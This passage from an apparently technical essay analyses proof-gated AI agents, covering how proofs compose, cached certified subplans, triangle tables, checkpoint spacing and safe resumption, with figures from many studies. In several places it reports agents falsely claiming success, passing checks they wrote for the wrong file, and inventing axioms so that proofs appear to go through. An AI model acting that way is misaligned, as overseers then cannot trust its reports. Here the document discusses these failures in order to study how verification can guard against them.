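Even if the agent can prove every part of a plan, the proofs may not combine into a proof of the whole. Suppose the plan is to build a bridge, and one proof establishes that the piers can carry 400 tonnes, while the proof for the deck assumes they can carry 500. Both proofs are valid, but together they don't prove that the bridge will stand. The piers might actually carry 600 tonnes, in which case the design is good and only the statement about the piers is too weak.

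Program verifiers use contracts for this purpose. As *VERDICT* (2026) explains, a function's contract lists preconditions, which the caller must meet, and postconditions, which the function guarantees when it finishes. Once the verifier has proved the contract, callers can rely on it and ignore the code inside. Each step's postconditions must therefore be strong enough to imply the next step's preconditions. If each of n parts gets a proof with chance p and each of the n − 1 joins fits with chance c, all independently, the whole succeeds with chance

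p^n × c^(n−1).

For 20 parts with p = 0.95 and c = 0.9, the chance of certifying the whole plan is about 5 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if all the joins fit.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested whether language models can write contracts that fit together. Their benchmark, DafnyCOMP, has 400 programs of two to five functions each, written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. In 300 of the programs, the functions form a simple chain. Models that had verified more than 58 per cent of programs on earlier single-function benchmarks almost never succeeded on DafnyCOMP, and the best verified 2 per cent of the chains within eight attempts.

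In a typical failure, a function correctly added up the digits of a number, but the model left out the postcondition that the result is never negative. The next function required a non-negative number, so the verifier rejected the program. In a 2025 preprint with 300 programs and somewhat different results, Xu and colleagues traced 39 per cent of 900 failures to contracts too fragile in this way.

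A 58 per cent success rate on single functions would predict about 17 per cent for a chain of average length (3.2 functions), if the parts were independent and always fitted together. The gap between 17 and 2 per cent suggests that joining the parts is a serious problem in itself. The gap overstates this problem, though, because the benchmark uses functions with unusually complicated control flow and asks for contracts, while the best-known earlier benchmark asked mainly for hints inside the code.

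The models were also weaker than today's. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) verified 92.7 per cent of the programs in DafnyBench, compared with 68 per cent for the best of the models originally tested. This is strong evidence of progress in verifying individual parts, though DafnyBench doesn't test in the same way whether the parts fit together.

*Vero* seems to point in the opposite direction from DafnyCOMP, since specifications that referred to another module were hardly any harder to prove. This is probably because people had already written *Vero*'s specifications and function types, whereas the models in DafnyCOMP had to write the contracts themselves. Crossing a boundary between modules is fairly easy if someone has correctly stated what each side may rely on.

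*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), a study of repairs to real software, supports this reading. Giving Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification raised its success rate at resolving bug reports from 85.0 to 95.1 per cent. When the model had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. Only 56 per cent of its specifications passed an audit, and most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour.

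A whole-plan proof has the advantage that if parts of the plan don't fit together, the proof fails before the agent acts. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many AI agents working in parallel to verify a small operating system, in a proof of 1.6 million lines. The researchers didn't fully trust the specifications that the agents wrote for individual functions. If two parts of the system relied on conflicting assumptions, the proof checker rejected the theorem about the whole system. So people had to read only the top-level statement carefully, and an agent could repair the rest.

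That statement needs care. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) treats a verifier's acceptance as the weakest of three tests, because a program can pass without guaranteeing anything meaningful. The gate should therefore write the target theorem itself, as the Airlock does. Contracts within the proof need less care, because a useless one only makes the final theorem harder to prove.

### Whole-plan checks of AI agents' plans

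Some systems already check a language-model agent's plan before the agent acts on it, though their guarantees are weaker than a whole-plan theorem. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model translates each written plan and its goal into a formal model, and a program called a model checker tests whether the plan reaches the goal. With GPT-5 as the translator, 99.4 per cent of the plans the system approved were valid. The system reached no verdict on about 7 per cent of all plans, and it rejected about 7 per cent of the valid plans on which it did reach one.

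GPT-5 did better, with almost no errors, when it judged the plans itself. The formal check was only as reliable as the translation, and in some cases the formal model passed although it didn't fully match the plan's intent. A proof-gated agent can avoid this by executing the formal plan that the proof covers, instead of the written plan it was translated from. It still has to trust the formal description of what each action does.

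*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks how the steps of an agent's workflow fit together, without proving the steps themselves. It represents the workflow in Lean as a graph of steps with preconditions and postconditions, which a language model writes, and checks that earlier steps establish whatever each later step needs. Before one software-repair workflow ran, the system found that the step for verifying a fix would not receive the evidence it needed from an earlier step, because the steps ran in isolation and nothing passed the evidence on.

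The check assumes that if a step's preconditions hold, the language model can carry out the step in a way that makes its postconditions hold. The paper calls this assumption LLMExec. Its formal version requires only that a good result exist, so even under this assumption, a workflow that passes the check can succeed but isn't guaranteed to. For the bridge, such a check could find that nobody passes the pier measurements to the deck builders, but not that the piers will crack.

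To test whether the check was useful, Wang, Huang and colleagues chose three workflows that passed it and three that failed it for each of two benchmarks, and ran them with five language models. On 50 hard software repairs, the passing workflows solved 58.3 per cent on average and the failing ones 43.5 per cent. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6 and 27.5 per cent. With so few workflows, other differences between them could explain part of the gap. The passing workflows still failed on about 42 per cent of the repairs, so checking the joins does not replace proving the steps.

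The system also has a stage that examines a finished run and looks for the step that broke its postconditions. For a task that is hard to abandon partway, such as building a bridge, the fault needs to be found sooner. If an event that the model ruled out happens after the agent has committed to a certified plan, the agent can be left partway through with a proof that no longer applies. It then needs either a new proof from its current state or an older certified plan that still works.

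## Reusing certified subplans

Much of an agent's work is repetitive. The agent that arranges the family's trip may book dozens of hotels a week for other customers. It can keep its booking routine together with a general proof that the routine is safe, and then prove only that the routine applies to each new case, instead of proving every booking safe from scratch.

A cached, certified subplan consists of a sequence of actions, σ, and a proved theorem about it. The theorem has a precondition P, a result R and a list of assumptions A. If the assumptions hold, carrying out σ from any state that satisfies P leads to a state that satisfies R.

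For a hotel, σ might consist of looking up the fee, reserving the room, paying and recording the confirmation. P is that the hotel is rated at least 7 and at least 700 euros remain in the budget. R is that the family has a room and the agent has committed at most 700 euros more. One assumption is that the payment provider never charges more than the limit the agent sets. If the gate compares values, as Fallenstein and Soares's does, the stored theorem is that V(s, σ) ≥ V(s, d) for every state s that satisfies P. The agent then completes the target theorem by proving P for the current state.

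*Proof-Carrying Plans*, by Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues, models this formally. It treats a plan as a program whose type consists of a start state and an end state. The type checker accepts an action only if the current state contains every fact the action needs, then updates the state with the action's effects before checking the next one. Extra facts don't prevent an action from being accepted, so a robot can pick up one block whether or not another block is on the table. But a subplan can make false a fact that a later subplan needs, for example by leaving a door open. A cached subplan should therefore list everything it may change, as well as what it achieves.

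Reuse takes four steps:

1. The suggester finds a stored subplan that would help and matches its variables to actual hotels, dates and prices.
2. It proves that P holds in the present state and that the assumptions in A are still in force.
3. The verifier checks this proof together with the stored one, and the agent carries out σ without further proofs.
4. The agent confirms that the new state satisfies the precondition of the next subplan. If it has already chosen that subplan, it can prove beforehand that R implies the next precondition.

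The models tested on DafnyCOMP often failed at the equivalent of the fourth step. Nobody has to trust the store, since the verifier can recheck a stored proof each time with little computation.

### How much reuse helps

Suppose stored subplans cover a share c of an agent's steps, and the agent never misses a proof on a covered step. The average chance of a proof at each step rises from p to

c + (1 − c)p.

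With c = 0.8 and p = 0.9, this is 0.98, and the chance of finishing a 50-step plan rises from 0.005 to 0.36. (If the library covers exactly 40 of the 50 steps, the chance is 0.9^10, or 0.35.)

| Steps (n), at p = 0.9 | No library | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 | c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.364 | 0.778 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.006 | 0.133 | 0.606 |
| 500 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.00004 | 0.082 |

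The chance of finishing a plan still falls as the plan gets longer, unless c, the share of steps the library covers, approaches 1. To finish half of its 1,000-step plans, the agent would need a library that covers 99.3 per cent of the steps.

Grouping steps into blocks reduces n, the number of proofs the agent needs, without changing p, the chance that each proof succeeds. If the 50-step plan consists of five stored ten-step blocks, and the agent can prove each block's precondition with chance 0.9, it finishes with chance 0.9^5, or 0.59. Ten separate proofs, each with chance 0.9, all succeed only 35 per cent of the time, so a ten-step block is an improvement whenever the agent can prove its precondition more often than that.

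The agent can also build its library when no plan is waiting for a proof. An overnight search would miss the deadline for a hotel booking, but it can still produce a theorem for next week's bookings.

### Triangle tables

The idea goes back to STRIPS, an early planner for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes from room to room. STRIPS described each action by its precondition, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes, and applied an action only after using a theorem prover to prove the precondition from its model of the world. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) added the triangle table, a way to store finished plans.

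Suppose the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. The plan has two steps, and its table looks like this:

| | Facts from the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1: go through the door | Robot in room 1; door joins the rooms | | |
| Before step 2: push the box back through the door | Box in room 2; door joins the rooms | Robot in room 2 | |
| At the end | | | Robot in room 1; box in room 1 |

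The left column lists everything the robot must prove before running the whole plan. It doesn't include the fact that the robot is in room 2, because step 1 makes that true. Grouping steps saves proofs because the agent has to prove only the facts that come from outside the block.

The table also records what the robot needs to start partway through. If it is already in room 2, the facts in the second row are enough for it to begin with the push. PLANEX, the program that supervised execution, used the tables to find the latest step from which the rest of a plan could run.

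Before storing a plan, the system replaced the names of particular rooms and boxes with variables and redid the precondition proofs. This kept the conditions that the proofs used, such as the requirement that the robot enter the room where the box is. It dropped accidental ones, such as the requirement that the box end up in the room where the robot started. In one run, when a box blocked the door the robot was about to use, PLANEX put different doors into the same stored plan and sent the robot around through another room.

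Careless generalisation can turn a true theorem into a false one. Fikes and colleagues describe a plan that pushes one box to one place and a second box to another. If the variables for the two boxes later stand for the same box, the stored result puts it in two places at once. Their system added a condition so that the first part of the result holds only if the boxes differ. An agent with a proof gate would have to prove the general version before storing it, so the faulty one would never enter the library.

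Stored plans cut STRIPS's total time on four test problems from 34 minutes to 18. STRIPS could not solve a fifth problem, which took 11 steps, without stored plans, but solved it in about nine minutes with them. A later series of eight problems ended in a 19-step plan. These results measure time, not missed proofs, but a faster search means fewer misses for an agent with a deadline. A recent blog post that borrows the paper's title, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, reports that two of the paper's ideas, replacing constants with variables and working backwards from the goal, can still produce policies that beat the state of the art in planning.

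Fikes and colleagues (1972) also note that a large block can have so many facts in its precondition that the theorem prover is unlikely to prove them all. If a block needs 30 outside facts and the agent proves each with chance 0.98, independently, the block is usable only 55 per cent of the time. They suggest planning with the main preconditions first and leaving details, such as whether a door is open, until later. An agent that acts only on proof can't ignore whether the door is open, but it could store a version of the plan that opens any closed door it meets, which removes that fact from the precondition.

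### Controllers that hand over to one another

*Triangle Tables* (Nilsson, 1985) proposed developing the tables into a general programming language for robots, in which several actions could run at once. But a list of facts is an awkward way to describe a moving robot, because the robot never reaches exactly the state its plan specifies.

Robert Burridge, Alfred Rizzi and Daniel Koditschek addressed this in 1999 with a robot that bats a ball into the air with a paddle. Each of its controllers works from any state in one region and brings the ball into a smaller region. One controller can hand over to another if the region where it ends lies inside the region where the other can start. The designers began with a controller that brings the ball to rest at the goal, then repeatedly added controllers that end where an existing one can start. The robot could then catch a thrown ball and bat it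 past an obstacle before bringing it to rest on the paddle.

A chain like this tolerates small errors, because the ball may arrive anywhere in the next controller's starting region. In 2017, Anirudha Majumdar and Russ Tedrake used the same principle for a library of flight manoeuvres. For each manoeuvre, they computed in advance a region that a small aeroplane provably would not leave if disturbances such as wind stayed within a given bound. The aeroplane could then combine manoeuvres in flight to avoid obstacles, looking up the guarantees because it had no time to derive new ones.

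A prover can also check the joins beforehand, working out which routines can follow which. A library of 100 routines has 9,900 ordered pairs of different routines to check. During a task, the agent then needs a proof only for the first routine in a chain, provided nothing else interferes.

### When a large library slows the agent down

A library takes time to search. Fikes and colleagues warned that a system that never forgets a plan could be swamped by its own store, though they did not test this. In the late 1980s, Steven Minton studied the problem in a planner called PRODIGY and named it the utility problem. He estimated the value of a piece of stored knowledge as

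(average saving when it applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking whether it applies.

A rule that saves ten seconds once in 1,000 steps saves an average of 0.01 seconds per step. If checking the rule takes 0.05 seconds at every step, the planner runs faster without it.

When a proof-gated agent has a time limit, searching its library of stored subplans lowers p, its chance of finding a fresh proof, because it has less time left to look for one. Suppose the agent has 60 seconds for each step and would find a fresh proof in that time with probability 0.9, and that each second of search has the same chance of success if the earlier ones have failed. If it first checks 10,000 stored subplans at five milliseconds each, that takes 50 seconds and leaves ten for a fresh proof, which cuts p to 0.32. Even if the library covers 80 per cent of steps, the agent finishes a 50-step plan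 only 0.07 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent without a library.

Deleting most of the library can fix this. If the 1,000 most useful subplans cover 75 per cent of steps, searching them takes five seconds, and the agent finishes 21 per cent of its plans. STRIPS deleted any stored plan that a longer one contained, so only two plans remained after the five test problems. A good index would also help, as would searching the library while looking for a new proof.

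In a proof-gated agent, the untrusted suggester does the matching, so it can let a language model guess which subplan fits, and a bad guess will only waste some time.

### Why adapting an old plan can be harder than making a new one

Stored plans often almost fit a new task, so it is tempting to modify them. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, examined how hard this is in the worst case. In their version of the problem, the planner has an old plan and must decide whether some plan for the new task keeps at least k of the old steps.

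Deciding whether a new plan can keep k steps of an old one is PSPACE-complete in general, just like planning from scratch, so having the old plan doesn't guarantee a saving. For some restricted kinds of task, deciding whether a new plan exists takes polynomial time, but deciding whether one exists that keeps k old steps is NP-complete, even if the new goal differs from the old one in a single fact. The difficulty comes from the demand to keep old steps. For example, a traveller whose meeting moves to the next town may find a new route quickly, but could take much longer to work out how to keep as many of the old trains as possible.

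An agent that runs a cached subplan unchanged does not face this problem. It needs to prove only the subplan's precondition, and it can drop the subplan and plan afresh whenever that looks easier. Nebel and Koehler themselves think reuse may well be faster in some situations, and they note that existing systems did not insist on keeping as many old steps as possible. Their result is a good reason not to require this, but only a weak reason to avoid libraries.

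Their more relevant result is that matching a stored problem to a new one is NP-hard in general, because the planner may have to try many ways of pairing the objects. If a subplan has ten variables and each must be assigned a different object from a set of 20, there are about 670 billion possible assignments. Restricting each variable to one type, such as hotels or dates, removes most of them. But if the suggester runs out of time before it finds the right match, the agent misses a proof even though its library contained what it needed.

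Changing a plan can also invalidate its certificate, since removing one step may take away a fact that another step needs. Triangle tables help with simple cuts because they record which step supplies each fact. In one example from the 1972 paper, the system needed only two results of a seven-step plan, so it traced them back through the table and kept only the three steps they depended on.

### What each new use must check again

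A stored proof remains mathematically valid, but its assumptions about the world can become false. Suppose the payment provider starts adding a currency fee after each payment, so the stored hotel routine may now spend more than 700 euros. If the agent's model still excludes the fee, the proof passes and the family may go over budget. An outdated assumption can therefore be more dangerous than a missed proof.

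Small risks to the assumptions add up as well. If a subplan depends on ten assumptions, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in any month, only 30 per cent of subplans like it are still valid after a year. If many subplans depend on the same service, a single change to it can invalidate them all at once. The agent can limit the damage by recording the assumptions behind each proof and renewing affected proofs before a plan needs them.

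Ciliberto and colleagues, who require a proof at every tool call, propose organising this work into capability modules. A module packages tools with models of what they can do, an account of how their records relate to the world, and proofs that hold under stated conditions. For example, a payment module enters each payment instruction in a protected register before sending it, because the provider may charge the account as soon as the instruction arrives. The proof that the register contains every instruction requires that only this module may change the register or issue instructions, and that entries never disappear. Neither condition depends on the budget, so contracts with different budgets can reuse the proof.

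A new contract needs confirmation that the conditions still hold, as well as its own proofs about its clauses and control routine. If it combines modules, it also needs a proof that they do not interfere. For instance, a shop may charge for an earlier purchase while a hotel booking is running. This is harmless only if the payment module allows for charges that arrive while it is idle. Extra records need similar care because later events can make some of them false. If a hotel cancels a booking, an entry meaning that the hotel confirmed it stays true, but an entry meaning that the room is still reserved does not.

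These modules mainly raise p. Every call still needs a proof, but a stored lemma about the most a payment can cost may reduce that proof to simple arithmetic. A module can also lower n by adding a purchase tool that books, pays and links the two records in a single call, which is close to a cached subplan. If a provider changes its rules, people can follow the recorded dependencies to find the contracts that need review. Ciliberto and colleagues have not measured how much reusing lemmas helps.

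Abrich does have measurements, but they are for stored procedures without proofs. After CommitJIT verifies the result of a run, it turns the run into a script that repeats the work without calling a language model. On each replay, it matches the steps to the controls now on the page and reads the saved record back. Abrich tested this on 60 workflows in four real programs, including a recipe manager and a code-hosting site. Each workflow had to keep working after the program moved to a newer version.

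| Method | Correct, out of 60 | Reported as successful | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stored skills without read-back | 42 | 53 | 11 |
| CommitJIT without an index of the page's current controls | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| CommitJIT with that index | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 without CommitJIT | 56 | 58 | 2 |
| Claude 5.5 without CommitJIT | 57 | 59 | 2 |
| CommitJIT with either of these models | 60 | 60 | 0 |

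With the index, 93.3 per cent of the procedures kept working without human help. Two methods each got 42 procedures right, but the one that read the records back also exposed the failures that the other reported as successes. Better matching then got another 14 right.

The last four procedures failed because the new version changed what the page required, for example by adding a compulsory field. A coding model repaired them on an offline copy of the page in which symbols replaced private data. CommitJIT adopted each repair only after it worked on the live page and passed the read-back. A proof-gated agent could follow the same routine, with a new proof in place of the read-back. If every upgrade broke the same share of procedures and none were repaired, only half would still work after ten upgrades.

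Capable models did almost as well without stored procedures, so most of the gain from replay was in speed. Gemini 4 took about 22 seconds on a typical workflow and Claude 5.5 about 40, while a replay took about two seconds and made no model calls. The difference in reliability could matter more over long plans, but 60 workflows are too few to establish how much. Succeeding on all 60 is compatible with a true success rate of 94 per cent, and at that rate an agent would complete a chain of 50 workflows only about 5 per cent of the time.

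## Resuming from the last certified state

Even an agent with a large library of certified subplans will miss a proof somewhere in a long enough plan. How much this sets the agent back depends on what happens to the work already done. An agent that can stop and wait should save its state after certified steps and retry from the last saved state. A moving car can't stop and wait, so its controller needs a safe fallback when no proof arrives, and the natural choice is the rest of the last plan it certified.

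### How much work a checkpoint saves

A checkpoint is a saved state, reached by certified steps, from which the agent can continue after a failure. Suppose an agent has no checkpoints, and each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. If the agent misses a proof, it must return to the start and find every proof again.

Let S_k be the average number of attempts it needs to complete k steps. To complete step k, the agent first has to complete k − 1 steps, which takes S_(k−1) attempts, and then make one attempt at step k. That last attempt succeeds with chance p, so on average the agent goes through the whole cycle 1/p times:

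S_k = (S_(k−1) + 1)/p, with S_0 = 0.

Working upwards from zero gives

S_n = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^n = (p^(−n) − 1)/(1 − p).

If each attempt at a step has probability p = 0.9 of being certified, an agent whose default undoes its work needs about 1,930 attempts on average to finish a plan of n = 50 steps. An agent that keeps every certified step needs an average of 1/p attempts per step, or n/p ≈ 56 in all. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the plan becomes five ten-step plans that each need about 18.7 attempts, for a total of about 93.

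Saving a state may also cost something. The next table counts each save as the equivalent of zero, one or five proof attempts.

| Steps between checkpoints (p = 0.9, n = 50) | Saving is free | A save costs 1 attempt | A save costs 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 106 | 306 |
| 2 | 59 | 84 | 184 |
| 5 | 69 | 79 | 119 |
| 10 | 93 | 98 | 118 |
| 25 | 259 | 261 | 269 |
| 50 | 1,930 | 1,931 | 1,935 |

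Even a few badly placed checkpoints eliminate most of the attempts. A single checkpoint halfway through the plan cuts the number from 1,930 to 259.

An agent can also save its proofs without saving its state. If it returns to exactly the same starting state, the old proofs still apply, and it needs to find only the missing one. It then makes 56 proof attempts and carries out about 186 actions, compared with about 1,740 actions if it loses its proofs as well. This would suit a task in which actions take little time or compute and proofs take a lot.

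### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated the same arithmetic with a story about two watchmakers, Hora, who prospers, and Tempus, who loses his shop. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers phone them often. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he takes a call he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

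Simon supposed that the phone has a 1 in 100 chance of ringing while a watchmaker adds a part, and calculated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computer science course at MIT, corrects this figure using the formula above. Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps per watch. Hora needs 10.57 steps for each of 111 subassemblies, 1,174 in total, so Tempus takes 1,973 times as long.

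Simon's method in effect counts five parts for each of Hora's attempts at a subassembly. That is about right when a phone call interrupts the attempt, but nine attempts in ten succeed, and those take all ten parts.

Hora's checkpoints bring his design to 1,110 joins, compared with 1,000 for Tempus's, so he does 11 per cent more work when neither is interrupted. Simon used the story to explain why complex systems in nature tend to consist of stable parts. A system that can pause at stable intermediate forms takes far less time to evolve. For a proof-gated agent, the certified states are the stable forms, and the designer can choose where to put them.

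### How far apart to put checkpoints

In 1974, John Young worked out the best spacing for long computations on machines that sometimes crash. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a simplified derivation. Suppose saving takes time T_s, the machine fails once every T_f on average, and it saves after every T_c of work. Saving uses up a share T_s/T_c of the time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs a share T_c/(2T_f). The sum of the two is smallest when

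T_c = √(2 T_f T_s).

A machine that fails once a day and takes five minutes to save should therefore save every two hours. For a proof-gated agent, T_f is 1/(1 − p) steps. At p = 0.9, the formula gives a checkpoint interval of about 4.5 steps if a save takes one attempt and ten steps if it takes five, which agrees with the table.

The formula assumes that the machine detects a failure at once. Zhao and colleagues derive a version for language-model agents in which a checker finds errors only after a segment is finished, so the agent loses the whole segment instead of half. The best interval then shrinks to roughly √(c/ε), where c is the compute a check takes and ε is the chance of an error at each step. They tested this on the 16-step arithmetic chains described earlier, with each check counted as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Among the intervals tested, the predicted best were 4, 8 and 16 steps,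 and the measurements agreed in all three cases.

Both formulas also assume that lost work takes as long to redo as it took the first time. Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *RippleCP*, found otherwise for a coding agent without a proof gate. They drove the agent to the same failure with and without a checkpoint and timed its recovery. The first checkpoint protected 156.5 seconds of work and saved 100 seconds. A second one, a step later, protected another 41.8 seconds of work but saved no measurable time. An agent restored to an earlier state works out a solution again and may find a shorter route. The study covered only 12 tasks of three or four steps each, so it is weak evidence about long plans, but it is a good reason to measure recovery time before adding many checkpoints.

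### When the agent can safely continue

Restoring a state helps only if the agent actually returns to it. A program can restore its files from a copy, for example, but not last week's hotel prices. If the world doesn't change while the agent searches, every certified step is already a checkpoint, with no extra work. If the world has changed, the agent must prove that the current state still meets the next step's precondition, as it would for a cached subplan.

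The agent must also know which state to return to, which is difficult without a gate. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs and found that agents never noticed their first mistake in 38.5 per cent of the runs that contained one. When they asked six leading models to find the first mistake, the best result was 26.8 per cent of software-engineering runs and 32.3 per cent of computer-use runs. An agent that can't locate its mistake can't tell which checkpoints came before it. A proof-gated agent notices a missed proof immediately and has a record of its last certified state. Neither helps with a fault that its model leaves out, because that fault may already be present in several certified states.

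A restored agent may repeat an action that affects other systems. For example, if it pays for a hotel and crashes before saving a checkpoint, it resumes from the older checkpoint and pays again. Saving first doesn't solve the problem, because a crash before the payment leaves a checkpoint that records a payment the agent never sent. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) tests both orders by causing a failure between the two operations, and concludes that no ordering is enough by itself. The agent also needs outside help, such as a payment service that ignores repeated requests with the same reference number.

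Wang and colleagues point out that a language model may also word the request differently the second time, so a reference number computed from the request would not match. The number should come from the plan, for example "contract 7, step 12", which stays the same however the agent words the request.

Another solution is to keep a log, as the wrapper Abrich describes does. It writes a "pending" entry to disk before each commit and changes the entry to "committed" after reading the record back. After a crash, the wrapper compares pending entries with the records in the program, skips finished items and resumes at the first unfinished one. In the corrected crash tests, agents made no duplicates even without the wrapper, so its benefit there was to reduce model calls from 280 to 100. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) mentions a system that instead gives the restored agent stored responses to the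 actions it has completed, so that it doesn't repeat them.

Resuming can also restore an approval that a person withdrew after the agent saved its state, because the saved copy still contains it. The gate should therefore check approvals against a current record outside the agent's memory.

The hardest failures to recover from are those caused by something in the saved state itself. Suppose an agent has 2,000 euros to book three hotel nights for a family. It books the first night for 900 and the second for 700. Each booking has a valid proof that the total stays within budget, but neither proof shows that the remaining money will cover the rest of the trip. The agent has 400 euros left, and the cheapest hotel for the third night costs 450. No proof can exist for that booking, so every retry from the last certified state will fail. The agent has to cancel the second booking, return to the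 state before it and choose a cheaper hotel.

Such cases seem to be common among agents without a gate. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together. In 35 of them, restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the fault had spread to state the agents shared.

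Faults entered early, at a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents usually ignored it. They often replanned the next action while keeping the false belief that had caused the trouble.

These figures rest on the judgment of a language model that read each run. The researchers did not rerun the agents from restored states, so the 35 successes are hypothetical. They also chose tasks with little effect on the outside world, and in 92 runs no action touched a shared or third-party system. The proportion could be quite different for missed proofs, since some misses are just bad luck in the search.

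Still, the proportion of missed proofs that restoring the state can repair matters a great deal. Suppose it repaired 35 of every 95 but never the others. At p = 0.9, the agent would finish about 4 per cent of its 50-step plans. That is more than the 0.5 per cent it finishes if every miss is final, but far below the near certainty one would expect from the figure of 56 attempts. After a few misses at one checkpoint, the agent should therefore return to an earlier one, so it needs to keep several.

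### Verified success or an honest stop

*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) combines resumable steps with a rule about what an agent may claim. A language model first turns the goal into a sequence of states, each with a check that a computer can run, such as a software test. A scheduler wakes the agent at intervals. Each time, the agent starts a new session, loads the saved state, does one piece of work, runs the check and saves the result. If the process stops partway through, the saved state doesn't change and the next session tries again.

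Deng proves that a run that ends in "done" has achieved its goal, given three assumptions:

1. A check passes only if its condition really holds.
2. The program can reach "done" only if every check on the way has run and passed.
3. The conditions together imply the goal.

If the agent reports success, every check passed, by the second assumption. Every condition therefore holds by the first assumption, and the goal holds by the third, so the agent cannot report a false success. A check may still wrongly fail, but then the agent retries or stops with a recorded reason.

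The only harm from a missed check, as from a missed proof, is lost progress. In a pilot with four small programming tasks, all of Autopilot's programs were correct, but two runs reached the 15-minute limit before their final checks ran, so the system didn't report success for those two. An ordinary agent using the same model completed all four tasks and reported success.

The larger experiment compared three systems on 70 tasks, with 1,050 runs per system. Autopilot falsely reported success in 0.95 per cent of runs. The rate was 8.10 per cent for Reflexion, which has an agent reflect on its mistakes and try again, and 25.05 per cent for StateFlow, which divides the work into states as Autopilot does but lacks its rule about success.

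Deng attributes the remaining false reports to the third assumption. In one earlier test, the goal was a file called hello.py, but the model wrote checks for a file called hellopy.py. The agent then passed every check without doing what the user had asked. A whole-plan proof would remove this gap because it would have to show that the steps lead to the goal. Someone would still have to state the goal correctly. A version that handles money would also need one of the safeguards against repeated payments.

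### What to remember about failed attempts

A checkpoint can hold notes as well as results, and some notes do harm. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that verifies existing encryption software. It took 11.4 hours and $467 in model costs to write the internal specifications and proofs for a library that the messaging app Signal uses. People supplied the top-level contracts, a trusted library of basic facts and the order of work.

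CryptoProver keeps a registry of the modules it has proved, so later passes can skip them. A new attempt at an unfinished module starts in a fresh session but receives notes on earlier errors. The researchers found that outdated notes about failures made new agents give up too early, a problem they call "learned helplessness".

A note that a proof failed may be out of date because the agent has since proved a useful lemma, or because the earlier search had too little time. Giving up early can do a lot of harm over a long plan, because a few retries at each step can decide whether the agent finishes.

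Carrying all earlier output forward is no better. In an early version of the system, agents worked in long sessions that kept taking in their own previous output. They reported success on 97.1 per cent of the proof obligations, but an audit found that 11 proofs relied on axioms the agents had invented. In one repair attempt, an agent tried for 34 rounds to prove these 11 statements as they stood and proved none, because ten of them were false. In the next attempt, an agent in a fresh session restated the 11 properties correctly and proved them all in four rounds, for 45 dollars.

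Sun and colleagues stress the value of the fresh session, but the new statements must have mattered at least as much, since no session could have proved the ten false ones. Those false statements were a fault in the saved plan of the kind Wang and colleagues describe, and the fault disappeared only when the agent changed the plan.

The later version sensibly separates the two kinds of memory. It accepts a module only when the verifier and a set of mechanical checks pass, whatever the agent reports. If an agent breaks a serious rule, such as by inventing an axiom, the system returns to the last state that passed every check. If an agent asks to divide a difficult module into smaller lemmas, the next attempt gets more time and is told to divide it. A proof-gated agent could likewise record how long each failed search ran and which lemmas were available, so that it can check whether anything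 has changed before trying again.

### Keeping the last certified plan

Checkpoints don't help a car at motorway speed, because the car keeps moving while its computer searches. Control engineers encountered this problem in model predictive control long before language models existed. In this method, the controller plans the next N steps, carries out only the first, takes new measurements and plans again.

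A plan can obey every constraint for N steps and still end at full speed just in front of a wall. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) points out that a certificate for a limited period does not by itself guarantee that the controller will have an acceptable action later. Engineers therefore require every plan to end in a terminal set, which is a set of safe states where a simple controller can keep the system forever, such as standing still in a parking bay.

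With that requirement, the controller has a property called recursive feasibility: if it has an acceptable plan now, it will have one at every later step. The argument goes as follows:

1. The controller has a plan of N actions that obeys every constraint and ends in the terminal set.
2. It carries out the first action. The other N − 1 still lead to the terminal set.
3. It adds one action of the simple controller at the end, which keeps the system in the terminal set. This makes a new acceptable plan of N actions.
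4. The same argument applies at the next step, and so on without limit.

The new plan is the old one with an extra action at the end, so the controller doesn't have to search for it. It can look for a better plan, but if the search fails, it still has a safe action to take. *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves a version that covers repeated misses. After certifying one plan, the controller can follow it for up to N steps without certifying another, and the simple controller then keeps the system safe.

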